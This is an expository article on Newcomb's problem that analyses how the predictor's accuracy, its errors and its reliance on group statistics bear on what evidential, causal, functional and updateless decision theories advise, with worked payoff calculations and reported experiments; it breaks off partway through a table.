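# Newcomb's problem when the predictor is fallible or can forecast only some things

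## Newcomb's problem and the ways a predictor can fall short

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. When choosing, the agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but can no longer change what either box contains.

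The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Much of the discussion since then assumes a predictor who hardly ever errs. Real forecasters fall short of this in different ways. Some misread people now and then, and others know only what people of a certain kind tend to do. These differences matter because the leading theories of rational choice disagree about why a prediction should count in the decision at all, and therefore about which weaknesses in the predictor should change the agent's mind.

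### The payoffs and the two arguments

Write M for the possible prize in the opaque box ($1,000,000) and K for the sure prize in the transparent one ($1,000). The agent's four possible results are these:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the rows within each column. The prediction has already been made, so the column is fixed, and in either column taking both boxes pays K more. Gardner's 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes comments by Nozick that sharpen the point. Suppose the far side of the opaque box is glass and someone has been staring into it for a week. That person sees either a million dollars or nothing. The onlooker's presence doesn't seem to change the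 agent's problem, and whatever the onlooker sees, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more.

The expected-value argument rests instead on how people who make each choice are likely to fare. The predictor has very probably foreseen the agent's choice, so a one-boxer very probably collects M, while a two-boxer very probably finds the opaque box empty and leaves with K. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show how the same acts and sums support this reasoning once the columns become "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays M or nothing, and two-boxing pays K or M + K. Neither act is better in both columns, so the agent needs to know how likely each column is.

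Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he doesn't study. He has overlooked that studying raises his chance of passing. One-boxers think that two-boxers make a similar mistake. Nozick disagreed, and in the 1974 column he defended his view with an example about heredity. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried the gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would prefer an academic career to a career in baseball, but he reasons that choosing baseball would make it likelier that T was his father. Nozick called this "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. Two-boxers likewise think that their choice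 is evidence about whether the million is in the box but has no influence on whether it is there.

By contrast, of the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the other writers thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

### What four theories advise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's doing it. The value of an act A is the sum, over possible outcomes O, of Pr(O | A) × u(O), where Pr(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the act and u(O) is what the outcome is worth to the agent. This probability reflects whatever the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is excellent evidence of a full box, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The rule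 is immediately appealing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that anyone who rejects it must accept that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act when a more desirable one is available.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. The agent cannot now change the contents, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is therefore worth q × M, and two-boxing is worth q × M + K. Two-boxing is worth K more whatever q is, so CDT recommends it even when the predictor is nearly perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this to a predictor who is certain to be right, because the one-boxer is sure to get M but would have got more by taking both boxes. Causal theorists grant that one-boxers tend to leave richer,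 but they usually reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can add that someone who expected to face the problem would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, although one-boxing would still be a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes or models that procedure. An accurate predictor has, in effect, a copy of her reasoning, so when she imagines deciding to take one box, she imagines the copy reaching the same decision and the box being full. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she compares taking one box that is 99 per cent likely to be full with taking both boxes when that box is 99 per cent likely to be empty, and she takes one. FDT agrees with EDT here but ignores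 correlations that do not run through the agent's own procedure. A gene does not model anyone's deliberation, so an FDT agent in Nozick's story about the two fathers would become an academic.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of work by Wei Dai, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT. A UDT agent carries out the plan that looked best before it received its present information. Before the prediction, a plan to one-box has an expected payoff close to M and a plan to two-box close to K, so UDT recommends one-boxing. UDT and EDT differ when the opaque box is made transparent too. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about anything uncertain. A UDT agent still leaves the thousand, because following the plan to one-box made the million likely. FDT and UDT are policy-level theories, which evaluate a decision procedure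 or a whole plan of responses, while EDT and CDT evaluate a single act.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the prediction is right given the choice the agent makes, and suppose for now that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer gets M when the prediction is right and nothing otherwise. A two-boxer always gets K, and gets M on top of it when the predictor has erred. So, by EDT's reckoning:

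- one-boxing is worth R × M;
- two-boxing is worth K + (1 − R) × M.

If R is the predictor's accuracy, M is the prize that may be in the opaque box, and K is the guaranteed prize in the transparent box, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff given the choice made when R × M > K + (1 − R) × M. This simplifies to R > (M + K)/(2M). With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

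| Accuracy R | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold, 1/2 + K/(2M), depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that some authors use a smaller ratio of M to K, perhaps to make it more believable that the agent values each dollar equally. The threshold is 0.505 when M is a hundred times K and 0.55 when M is ten times K. With $1,000,000 in the opaque box, raising the threshold to 0.6 would require $200,000 in the transparent box.

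The words "given the choice" in the definition of R matter. Isaac Levi observed in 1975 that "right 90 per cent of the time" has more than one natural reading, and not every reading supports the calculation. If 95 per cent of people in a population two-box, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 95 per cent of the time, yet every one-boxer gets nothing.

As Neal reports, Nozick wrote in the 1969 essay that "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 each of us would take both boxes. He would therefore not have accepted 0.5005 as the point where the puzzle begins. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American instead computed 0.5005 as the cutoff, said they would one-box at or above it, and, in Nozick's words, saw "no problem at all".

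Later authors have mostly chosen a reliability somewhere in between. Neal cites work by Frank Arntzenius, Dmitri Gallow and Arif Ahmed that uses a predictor with 90 per cent reliability, and a paper by Ahmed and Huw Price that uses 95 per cent. Schmidtz and Wright also choose 90 per cent, to put a number on Nozick's phrase "enormous confidence". Others stay close to the original. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, keeps a predictor who is "(nearly) infallible". Neal believes that Nozick misjudged people and that many would one-box at 60 per cent. He also points out that the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers have the better average return, applies equally well at 51 per cent. If that argument is sound, its defenders have no reason to insist on 95 per cent.

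Nozick's remarks suggest that a reasonable person could two-box at R = 0.6 and one-box at R = 0.99. Neither EDT nor CDT allows this with these prizes, but an agent might hedge between them. In a later lecture, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick found no resolution of the problem "completely convincing" and thought it unreasonable to place absolute confidence in any one principle. If an agent gives weight w to EDT's valuation and 1 − w to CDT's, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by (2R − 1) × M − K and CDT puts two-boxing ahead by K, so the weighted sum favours one-boxing whenever w × (2R − 1) × M > K. This requires a weight on EDT of just over 0.5 per cent at R = 0.6 and about 0.1 per cent at R = 0.99. The agent would therefore switch where Nozick expected people to switch only if their weight on EDT falls between these two values.

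A better explanation is that people doubt whether a modest accuracy figure applies to them. Neal points out that if a predictor is 90 per cent accurate, you might suspect that you have an unusual trait, shared by fewer than one person in ten, that makes its success with everyone else irrelevant to your case. That suspicion is much harder to sustain if the predictor is 99.99 per cent accurate. Whether the doubt is justified depends on how the predictor works and why it sometimes fails.

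### Four shortcomings behind one figure

The simplest flaw is random error. The predictor has a faithful model of the agent, but something unrelated to the agent's reasoning occasionally corrupts the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators working the same sum. A cosmic ray may corrupt one of them, but each display is still a good guide to the other. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models such a predictor as forecasting one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α), where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes and α is the predictor's accuracy. This is equivalent to sampling from the agent's policy with probability 2α − 1 and tossing a fair coin otherwise. In the paper's experiment, the best choice switches from two boxes to one at α = 0.55, which is also the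 EDT threshold when M is ten times K.

If α = 0.9, the prediction follows the agent's decision procedure 80 per cent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin the other 20 per cent of the time, and half of those tosses are right by chance. Every agent faces the same odds, and in the 80 per cent of cases without a coin toss, a different decision procedure would have led to a different prediction.

A predictor can be highly accurate by relying on group statistics, without examining anyone's reasoning. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. If almost all philosophy students two-box, Cassandra can leave the opaque box empty for each of them and seldom be wrong. The box would still be empty if this student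 had found a brilliant argument for one-boxing that afternoon. If she knows how her fellow students choose, she can infer the contents before deciding, and her own choice then gives her no further evidence about them, because her group "screens off" her act from the prediction.

William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick singled out in Gardner's column, had seen the difficulty in 1974. He complained that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who choose one box with that of people who choose two, when the question is what a given individual would get from each choice. His objection is strong if the predictor is purely statistical, but much weaker if the predictor models the individual.

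Limited computing power leads to a different pattern of failures. The predictor may understand how the agent decides but be unable to finish the calculation before filling the boxes. Neal mentions a person who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result is effectively random to her until she does the sum, but a predictor able to simulate her thoughts in detail might foresee it. If her choice depended instead on a calculation that would take the predictor a year, the predictor would have to guess.

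Suppose that four people in five decide by reasoning short enough for the predictor to complete, and the fifth uses a year-long calculation. The predictor is always right about the short reasoners and right half the time about the long reasoners, so its overall accuracy is 0.9. For a short reasoner, R is 1, so one-boxing yields M and two-boxing yields K. For a long reasoner, R is 0.5, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 even under EDT. An agent who knows which kind of reasoner she is should use her own R in the formula rather than the 0.9 average.

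The remaining shortcoming is skill in only one domain. An editor who has read a columnist's work for twenty years may be able to forecast, almost word for word, her written answer to "one box or two?" but have no idea what she would do with a million dollars possibly within reach. If the prize depends on what she takes, the editor's success with her prose is irrelevant unless she decides what to do by writing out her reasons and then sticks to them. A record that mixes 800 flawless forecasts of what people wrote with 200 coin-toss forecasts of what they did also has an accuracy of 0.9. Nozick's 1974 wording makes this limitation easy to miss because part of the agent's confidence rests on the predictor's success with her choices "in many other situations", which is relevant only to the extent that the skill carries over to boxes.

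So an agent who knows only that R = 0.9 does not yet know how to interpret the number. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, for instance, supposes 67 earlier runs to convey the predictor's skill, but even a long record of correct predictions does not by itself show what the predictor would have forecast had the same person decided differently. An agent using EDT needs to know whether the figure still holds given everything she knows about herself, while an agent using FDT needs to know whether the prediction depends on how she decides. An agent using CDT can ignore both questions as long as her act does not influence the prediction.

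Neal gives an example in which the predictor's published accuracy is correct but misleading to a participant who relies on it. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using an unpredictable randomising device. A predictor who can tell the two halves apart forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 half and two-boxing for everyone else. The accuracy is 0.8 both among those who take one box and among those who take two, so the standard formula values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But a participant who has settled on 0.8, and knows how the predictor works, can deduce that the million is in the box. The prediction will therefore be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. She would get $1,000,000 from one box or $1,001,000 from both, so EDT now recommends taking both.

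## Evidential decision theory: what the agent's choice reveals

An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. A predictor's mistakes weaken that evidence, so she needs to know how weak it can become before she should switch from taking one box to taking both.

### The case for heeding the evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who set out the theory in 1965, saw no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring to hear that one has done it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes him as saying that the agent "makes the news". The causal theorist James Joyce does see a difference. He distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, from its "efficacy", its value in bringing about outcomes, and holds that efficacy should always decide the choice. A causal theorist can therefore hope to learn that she one-boxed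 and still think she ought to take both boxes. Evidentialists ask why a rational person would knowingly choose an act she would be sorry to hear she had chosen.

Leslie (1991) imagines evidence that would be very hard to set aside. The narrator has faced the two boxes 20,000 times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time he has found a message in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace", who had predicted his choice correctly. These were the narrator's own choices, so he has no reason to suspect that the professor succeeds only with other people. He has also chosen each option at least once, so the professor cannot have succeeded by making the same forecast every time.

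The evidentialist case for taking one box doesn't require a record this good. If the professor had been right about only 60 per cent of those who took one box and 60 per cent of those who took both, the narrator would still have done better on average by taking one box. A causal theorist will reply that the contents were already settled each time. The evidentialist agrees, but still has to estimate what is in the box, and what the narrator is about to do is evidence of this.

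### Unequal accuracy and Levi's objection

In this example the predictor is equally good with both choices. Many predictors would not be. Let R1 be the probability that the prediction is right given that the agent takes one box, and R2 the probability that it is right given that she takes both. Briggs, in *A Twist In A Solution To Newcomb’s Paradox*, sets up the expected values with separate accuracies of this kind. One-boxing is worth R1 × M, and two-boxing is worth K + (1 − R2) × M. One-boxing is therefore better when

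R1 × M > K + (1 − R2) × M,

which simplifies to R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M. With the usual prizes the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001.

| R1 | R2 | Sum | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | $200,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | $0 | $1,000 |

In the second row, EDT recommends one-boxing even though the predictor is wrong about four one-boxers in five, because one-boxers find the million 20 per cent of the time and two-boxers only 10 per cent of the time. The evidential gap is the difference between these two chances, R1 − (1 − R2). EDT recommends one-boxing when this gap is larger than K/M, which is one part in a thousand with the usual prizes.

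Levi (1978) objected in *Newcomb's many problems*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, that the usual description of the predictor does not determine these two numbers. If a share s of participants take one box, the predictor's overall success rate is s × R1 + (1 − s) × R2, and many pairs of accuracies give the same total. When one participant in ten takes one box, a predictor can be right 90 per cent of the time overall either by being 90 per cent accurate with both groups or by forecasting two-boxing for everybody.

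Neal reports that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem was that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90 per cent of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everyone. Stalnaker later acknowledged that he had been wrong about how people choose.

The strength of Levi's objection depends on how evenly people divide between the two choices. If half of them take one box, R1 + R2 is twice the overall success rate, so a rate of 90 per cent gives 1.8 however the errors are split between the two groups. More generally, the evidential gap is positive if the predictor does better than she would by always forecasting the more popular choice. Neal replies to Levi that the puzzle is about a skilled predictor, so we should read the accuracy as conditional on the choice. This is a reasonable way to state the puzzle, but someone told only that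 a predictor is "right 90 per cent of the time" still has to find out how common each choice is.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem is ambiguous about what the agent and the predictor each control. They describe two reasoners. "Fearful" assumes that the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given each choice, while the agent controls only how likely she is to take one box. Against a perfect predictor, Fearful takes one box. "Realist" assumes that the predictor controls only how likely each prediction is, and that the agent can set the probabilities of her choices independently of the prediction. Realist takes both boxes.

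Wolpert and Benford prove that these assumptions conflict. Suppose an agent takes one box half the time and the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time about either choice. She then takes one box 80 per cent of the time when the opaque box is full and 20 per cent of the time when it is empty. Realist requires her choice to be independent of the prediction, and here it isn't. With a predictor of any skill, her choice can be independent only if she always makes the same one.

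They conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because the conflict arises at almost any accuracy. The conflict does arise that widely, but Fearful's advice still depends on accuracy, because Fearful should take both boxes if R1 + R2 fell below 1.001. Neal also objects that Realist's assumption removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A causal theorist can accept that choices and predictions are correlated and deny only that the choice influences the prediction. Realist therefore represents CDT poorly, and CDT and EDT still disagree when everyone agrees on R1 and R2.

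### An experiment with unequal accuracies

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Shafir and Tversky gave 40 people a version of the problem. They had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. The participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. According to the instructions, 92 per cent of those who had chosen only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who had chosen both.

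These figures give R1 = 0.92 and R2 = 0.83. Under EDT, taking only Box B was worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and taking both was worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points. The accuracies add up to 1.75, far above the 1.08 needed for EDT to favour one box with these prizes. Of the 40 participants, 65 per cent took one box.

The program did not exist. Neal adds that the points were worth only about a dollar and the whole session lasted about 40 minutes, so participants had little reason to question the figures or think for long. The result also does not show that people reason as EDT recommends. Shafir and Tversky suspected "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could influence the box without believing it can.

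Shafir and Tversky also searched the data afterwards for a simple rule that could have predicted choices in the program's place. They found one, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. At those accuracies, one-boxing has an expected value of 175 points and two-boxing 92.5. Neal thinks the true accuracy was probably lower, because they chose the rule using the same 40 responses on which they tested it. Only 14 people took both boxes, so a single person changes the 71 per cent figure by about seven percentage points. But EDT would still recommend one-boxing if the rule were considerably less accurate, since with these prizes the threshold is 54 per cent when accuracy is the same for both groups.

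*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two later online studies in which people could take or refuse $1,000, knowing that a machine had already paid them $1,000,000 if it had predicted a refusal. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first study 84.8 per cent refused, but in the second only 33.7 per cent did, although the machine had made two million predictions without error. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected information about people before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, drawing attention to what would happen if the machine were wrong, and recruited people through a different website. After exclusions, many for wrong answers to the comprehension questions, 99 of 343 people remained in the first study and 92 of 320 in the second.

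Two-thirds of the second group thus rejected the option EDT recommends when the evidence for it was about as strong as it could be. They don't seem to have been applying Joyce's distinction either. Of the 61 who took the $1,000, 56 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it, whereas a causal theorist would expect refusal to be the better news. Surveys like these are a poor guide to which theory is right, but they show that people's choices depend heavily on the description of the predictor.

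### Screening off

In Viger, Hefer and Viger's story about Cassandra, the philosophy student's choice gives no evidence about the opaque box beyond what her group already gives. Neal points out that her classmates have just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box, so she can tell that her opaque box is empty, and EDT recommends taking both. The same reasoning applies when the forecast is partly random. Suppose Cassandra fills the box for a fraction f of philosophy students, chosen at random. A student who knows f should expect a full box with probability f whatever she chooses. One-boxing is then worth f × M and two-boxing f × M + K, which is the same comparison that CDT makes. Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing, and Neal thinks they meant to mock philosophers who take both boxes, but the student was right to take both even by EDT's standard.

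Neal then changes the story. The contestant has only just begun her philosophy degree after a career in military intelligence, and she has never heard what the other students think. If she considers herself a typical student, her choice is now evidence of what most of them would do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 95 per cent of philosophy students take one box and that 95 per cent take both, and knows that Cassandra forecasts the majority's choice. If she takes one box, she should be 95 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. One-boxing then has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. If she decides that her past career makes her unlike the other students, her choice is only weak evidence of theirs, and the gap between the two expected values shrinks.

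The prize is so large that screening off has to be almost complete before EDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose the newcomer hears some scoffing and now thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that most students take one box. If she still considers herself typical, taking one box would raise her estimate to about 1.9 per cent. Her expected payoff would be about $18,700 from taking one box and about $1,050 from taking both, so she should still take one. She should take both only if her initial estimate is below about one in 19,000. The contestant in the original story must therefore be nearly certain how her classmates choose, or must think that her own choice is little evidence of theirs.

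A participant's choice can also remain some evidence of what was predicted when she has other kinds of partial knowledge. If the predictor sorts people by something they cannot easily check, such as brain volume or a gene variant, her choice is evidence about which group she belongs to, and the published accuracy can apply to her in full. If she knows her group but not how its members choose, she may need to adjust that figure. In Neal's example, the predictor is 70 per cent accurate overall, and the two groups contain 80 and 20 per cent of the population. A participant who initially has no idea how either group chooses should put the accuracy at about 72 per cent if she belongs to the larger group and 63 per cent if she belongs to the smaller.

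In another of Neal's cases, the participant starts out thinking that both groups lean towards two-boxing, the larger group more strongly. If she belongs to the smaller group, she should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both. These probabilities add up to 1.056, so with the usual prizes EDT still favours one-boxing, which has an expected value of $769,000 against $714,000 for two-boxing. If the larger prize were only ten times the sure one, the sum would have to exceed 1.1 for EDT to favour one-boxing, so she should take both boxes.

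### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that an agent's awareness of her own mind will usually screen off her choice from the hidden condition that influences it. This is called the "tickle" defence because it supposes that the condition works through something the agent can feel. In Nozick's story about the two fathers, EDT appears to recommend that the man avoid an academic career because choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene. But the gene influences his career by giving him a liking for scholarship, and he can tell whether he has that liking before he chooses. Once he has taken it into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about the gene, and EDT permits him to become an academic.

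Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at the agent's first inclination. If she notices an inclination to take one box, she can infer that the opaque box is full, and if she notices an inclination to take both, she can infer that it is empty. Either way, EDT now recommends taking both. Ellery Eells, who developed this argument, distinguished in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding. The predictor's record supports beliefs of the first kind, but a decision should rest on beliefs of the second kind. Arif Ahmed applied the idea to Shafir and Tversky's experiment. He speculated that the participants thought the program identified the causes of their initial inclinations, in which case EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think that the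 participants believed it.

The defence fails if the predictor can foresee more than the agent's first inclination. Suppose an agent leans towards two boxes at first, thinks for an hour and decides to take one. A predictor who knew only her first inclination would have left the box empty, but one who could follow her reasoning would have foreseen the change of mind. With the second predictor, her decision gives her evidence about the box that her inclination did not. The defence helps Leslie's narrator even less, because he chose at random on many of his 20,000 trials and on those had no relevant inclination to notice.

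The tickle defence can also fail because people misread themselves. Suppose that half of all participants lean each way, that the predictor detects the leaning perfectly, and that 90 per cent of people follow it. An agent senses that she leans towards one-boxing, but such impressions are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If she takes one box, the chance that it is full is 99.9 per cent. If she takes both, she has some reason to think that she misread herself, and the chance falls to 91.7 per cent. That difference of about 0.08 makes one-boxing better by roughly $81,000 on average. If the sure prize were $100,000 instead of $1,000, the difference would be too small and she should take both. The tickle defence therefore requires either very accurate self-knowledge or prizes much closer in size than Nozick's.

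Eells also assumed that everyone facing the problem is rational. Neal objects that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, so predicting it would be easy. An agent in a real Newcomb problem has to allow for people who reason badly, and she may be unsure whether she is one of them.

### How much more the predictor knows

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, expresses this comparison between the agent's self-knowledge and the predictor's knowledge as a formula. He divides the agent into "Emma", who forms beliefs, and "Dan", who makes the choice. Emma is not certain what Dan will do. The predictor, Omega, starts from the same prior beliefs as Emma and has all of her data plus some of its own. Omega calculates the probability ω that Dan will take one box, then tosses a biased coin so that it puts the million in the opaque box with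 that probability.

Let p be Emma's own probability that Dan will take one box. She doesn't know ω, but her average estimate of it must equal p, because if she expected Omega's data to push the figure up she should already have raised her own. Let σ² be the variance of ω as Emma sees it, a measure of how far she expects Omega's figure to differ from hers. Hoang shows that the chance of a full box is

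- p + σ²/p if Dan takes one box;
- p − σ²/(1 − p) if Dan takes both.

The difference between these is the evidential gap, σ²/(p(1 − p)). Emma prefers one-boxing when the gap is at least K/M, which is the same rule as for R1 + R2. The denominator, p(1 − p), measures her uncertainty about Dan's choice, so the gap is the share of that uncertainty she expects Omega's extra data to remove.

Even a small share can favour one-boxing. Suppose p is 0.5 and Emma thinks that Omega's figure is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Then σ² is 0.01 and the gap is 0.04. Omega will be right only 52 per cent of the time, but one-boxing is worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000. If Emma expects Omega's figure to be 0.49 or 0.51, the gap drops to 0.0004 and two-boxing is better by $600. If Omega has no data that Emma lacks, σ² is zero and she prefers two-boxing whatever the prizes. If she instead expects Omega to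 be almost certain what Dan will do, she prefers one-boxing as long as M is larger than K.

Hoang's assumption that Omega knows everything Emma knows is strong. A real predictor might have studied thousands of similar people but have no access to the agent's private thoughts. Hoang expects the same pattern to hold when each side has information that the other lacks, but he has not proved it. If Emma knows everything Omega knows, she can work out ω for herself. Screening off then applies again, and she should take both boxes, provided that the coin toss is independent of Dan's choice.

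### Why accuracy is not a fixed number

So far we have assumed that the predictor's accuracy stays fixed while the agent decides. In practice it depends on how people behave, which can change with circumstances such as the size of the sure prize. Raising K raises the accuracy that EDT requires, but it may also tempt more people to take both boxes, and a predictor who learned from choices made with the smaller prize may then do worse. The two online studies suggest how large such errors could be. Someone who forecast one-boxing for everybody after seeing the first study would have been right about 84.8 per cent of its participants, but only 33.7 per cent of those in the second.

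Announcing the predictor's accuracy can change it. Neal describes a possible spiral in which telling people that the predictor is 70 per cent accurate changes their behaviour so that only 65 per cent is achievable. Telling them 65 per cent then makes only 60 per cent achievable, and so on down to 50. He thinks this unlikely, because people who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often without becoming harder to predict. Whether announcements affect accuracy is an empirical question, and an agent should want a record of the predictor's accuracy with people who faced the same prizes and heard the same claims about the predictor as she has.

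Random choice affects accuracy more directly. Nozick ruled it out in his 1969 essay by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to emptying the box for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Without it, the result depends on how the predictor treats a randomiser. The predictor could go with whichever choice is more likely. It could also fill the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box, an approach Neal attributes to Scott Aaronson. The table gives the results for an agent who will take one box with probability 0.6, which the predictor knows exactly.

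| How the predictor treats a randomiser | Chance of a full box | Accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes with the more likely choice | 1 | 0.6 | $1,000,400 |
| Fills the box with matching probability | 0.6 | 0.52 | $600,400 |
| Always leaves the box empty (Nozick) | 0 | 0.4 | $400 |

An agent who was certain to take one box would get $1,000,000 in each case. Randomising therefore earns more only against the predictor who goes with the more likely choice, and only slightly more. Suppose this predictor is fallible and correctly identifies the more likely choice 90 per cent of the time. Always taking one box is then worth $900,000, and taking one box with probability 0.6 is worth $900,400. But she would presumably find it harder to tell a probability of 0.6 from 0.4 than to tell a firm intention to take one box from a firm intention to take both. If randomising raises her chance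 of a mistake by even 0.04 percentage points, the gain disappears.

These averages apply before the agent uses her randomising device. Once she has used it, an EDT agent who knows how the predictor works will want to take both boxes, like the participant in Neal's example who had settled on 0.8. She can average $1,000,400 only if the predictor expects her to obey the device, and a good predictor has no reason to expect that of an agent who would ignore it at the last moment.

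## Causal decision theory: statistical predictors and simulated agents

An agent who follows CDT can accept that the predictor is accurate and still take both boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about either choice. While she is sure that she will take one box, she should be 90 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, so CDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000. If she becomes sure that she will take both, her confidence should fall to 10 per cent, and the values fall to $100,000 and $101,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in each case. With a more accurate predictor, the values would change more with her intentions, but the difference between them would still be $1,000.

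### Control over beliefs and control over boxes

Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* isolates the disagreement with EDT in a simpler case. An agent can take the box on her left or the one on her right. A predictor who never errs has put $100 in both boxes if he foresaw that she would take the left one, and $10 in both if he foresaw that she would take the right. EDT recommends the left box, because taking it is a sign that each box holds $100. CDT is indifferent, because the two boxes always hold the same amount. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 for the left box. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think the payment pointless, because the agent could get the same sum from the right box for free.

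With a fallible predictor of accuracy R, an EDT agent would pay at most $90 × (2R − 1), which is $72 at an accuracy of 0.9 and $18 at 0.6. The friend would object to her paying anything.

Gallow thinks people favour the left box because they confuse control over what they have reason to believe about the contents with control over the contents. The agent has the first kind of control, because she chooses which box to take, but not the second. He advises her to adopt the viewpoint of a better-informed onlooker, like the one who looks into Nozick's glass-sided box. The philosopher David Lewis accused one-boxers of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

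### Building a predictor from group statistics

This argument is easier to resist when nobody knows how the predictor works. Ahmed called even a version with 90 per cent accuracy "science-fictional". In his August 2026 paper, Neal responds by describing a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could build today. It relies on the fact that groups of people differ in almost everything. Philosophy students probably differ from other people in fondness for popcorn and skill at backgammon, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box.

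The predictor sorts participants into groups and uses three numbers for each group:

- w is the group's share of the population;
- q is the proportion of its members who would take one box;
- p is the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member of the group.

The accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are then

R1 = Σ p q w / Σ q w and R2 = Σ (1 − p)(1 − q) w / Σ (1 − q) w,

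where each sum runs over all the groups. In the first formula, the denominator is the share of the population who would take one box, and the numerator is the share who would take one box and for whom the predictor would forecast it. The second formula does the same for two-boxers.

Neal works through an example with two groups. Group A has 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members take one box. Group B has the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people:

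| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |

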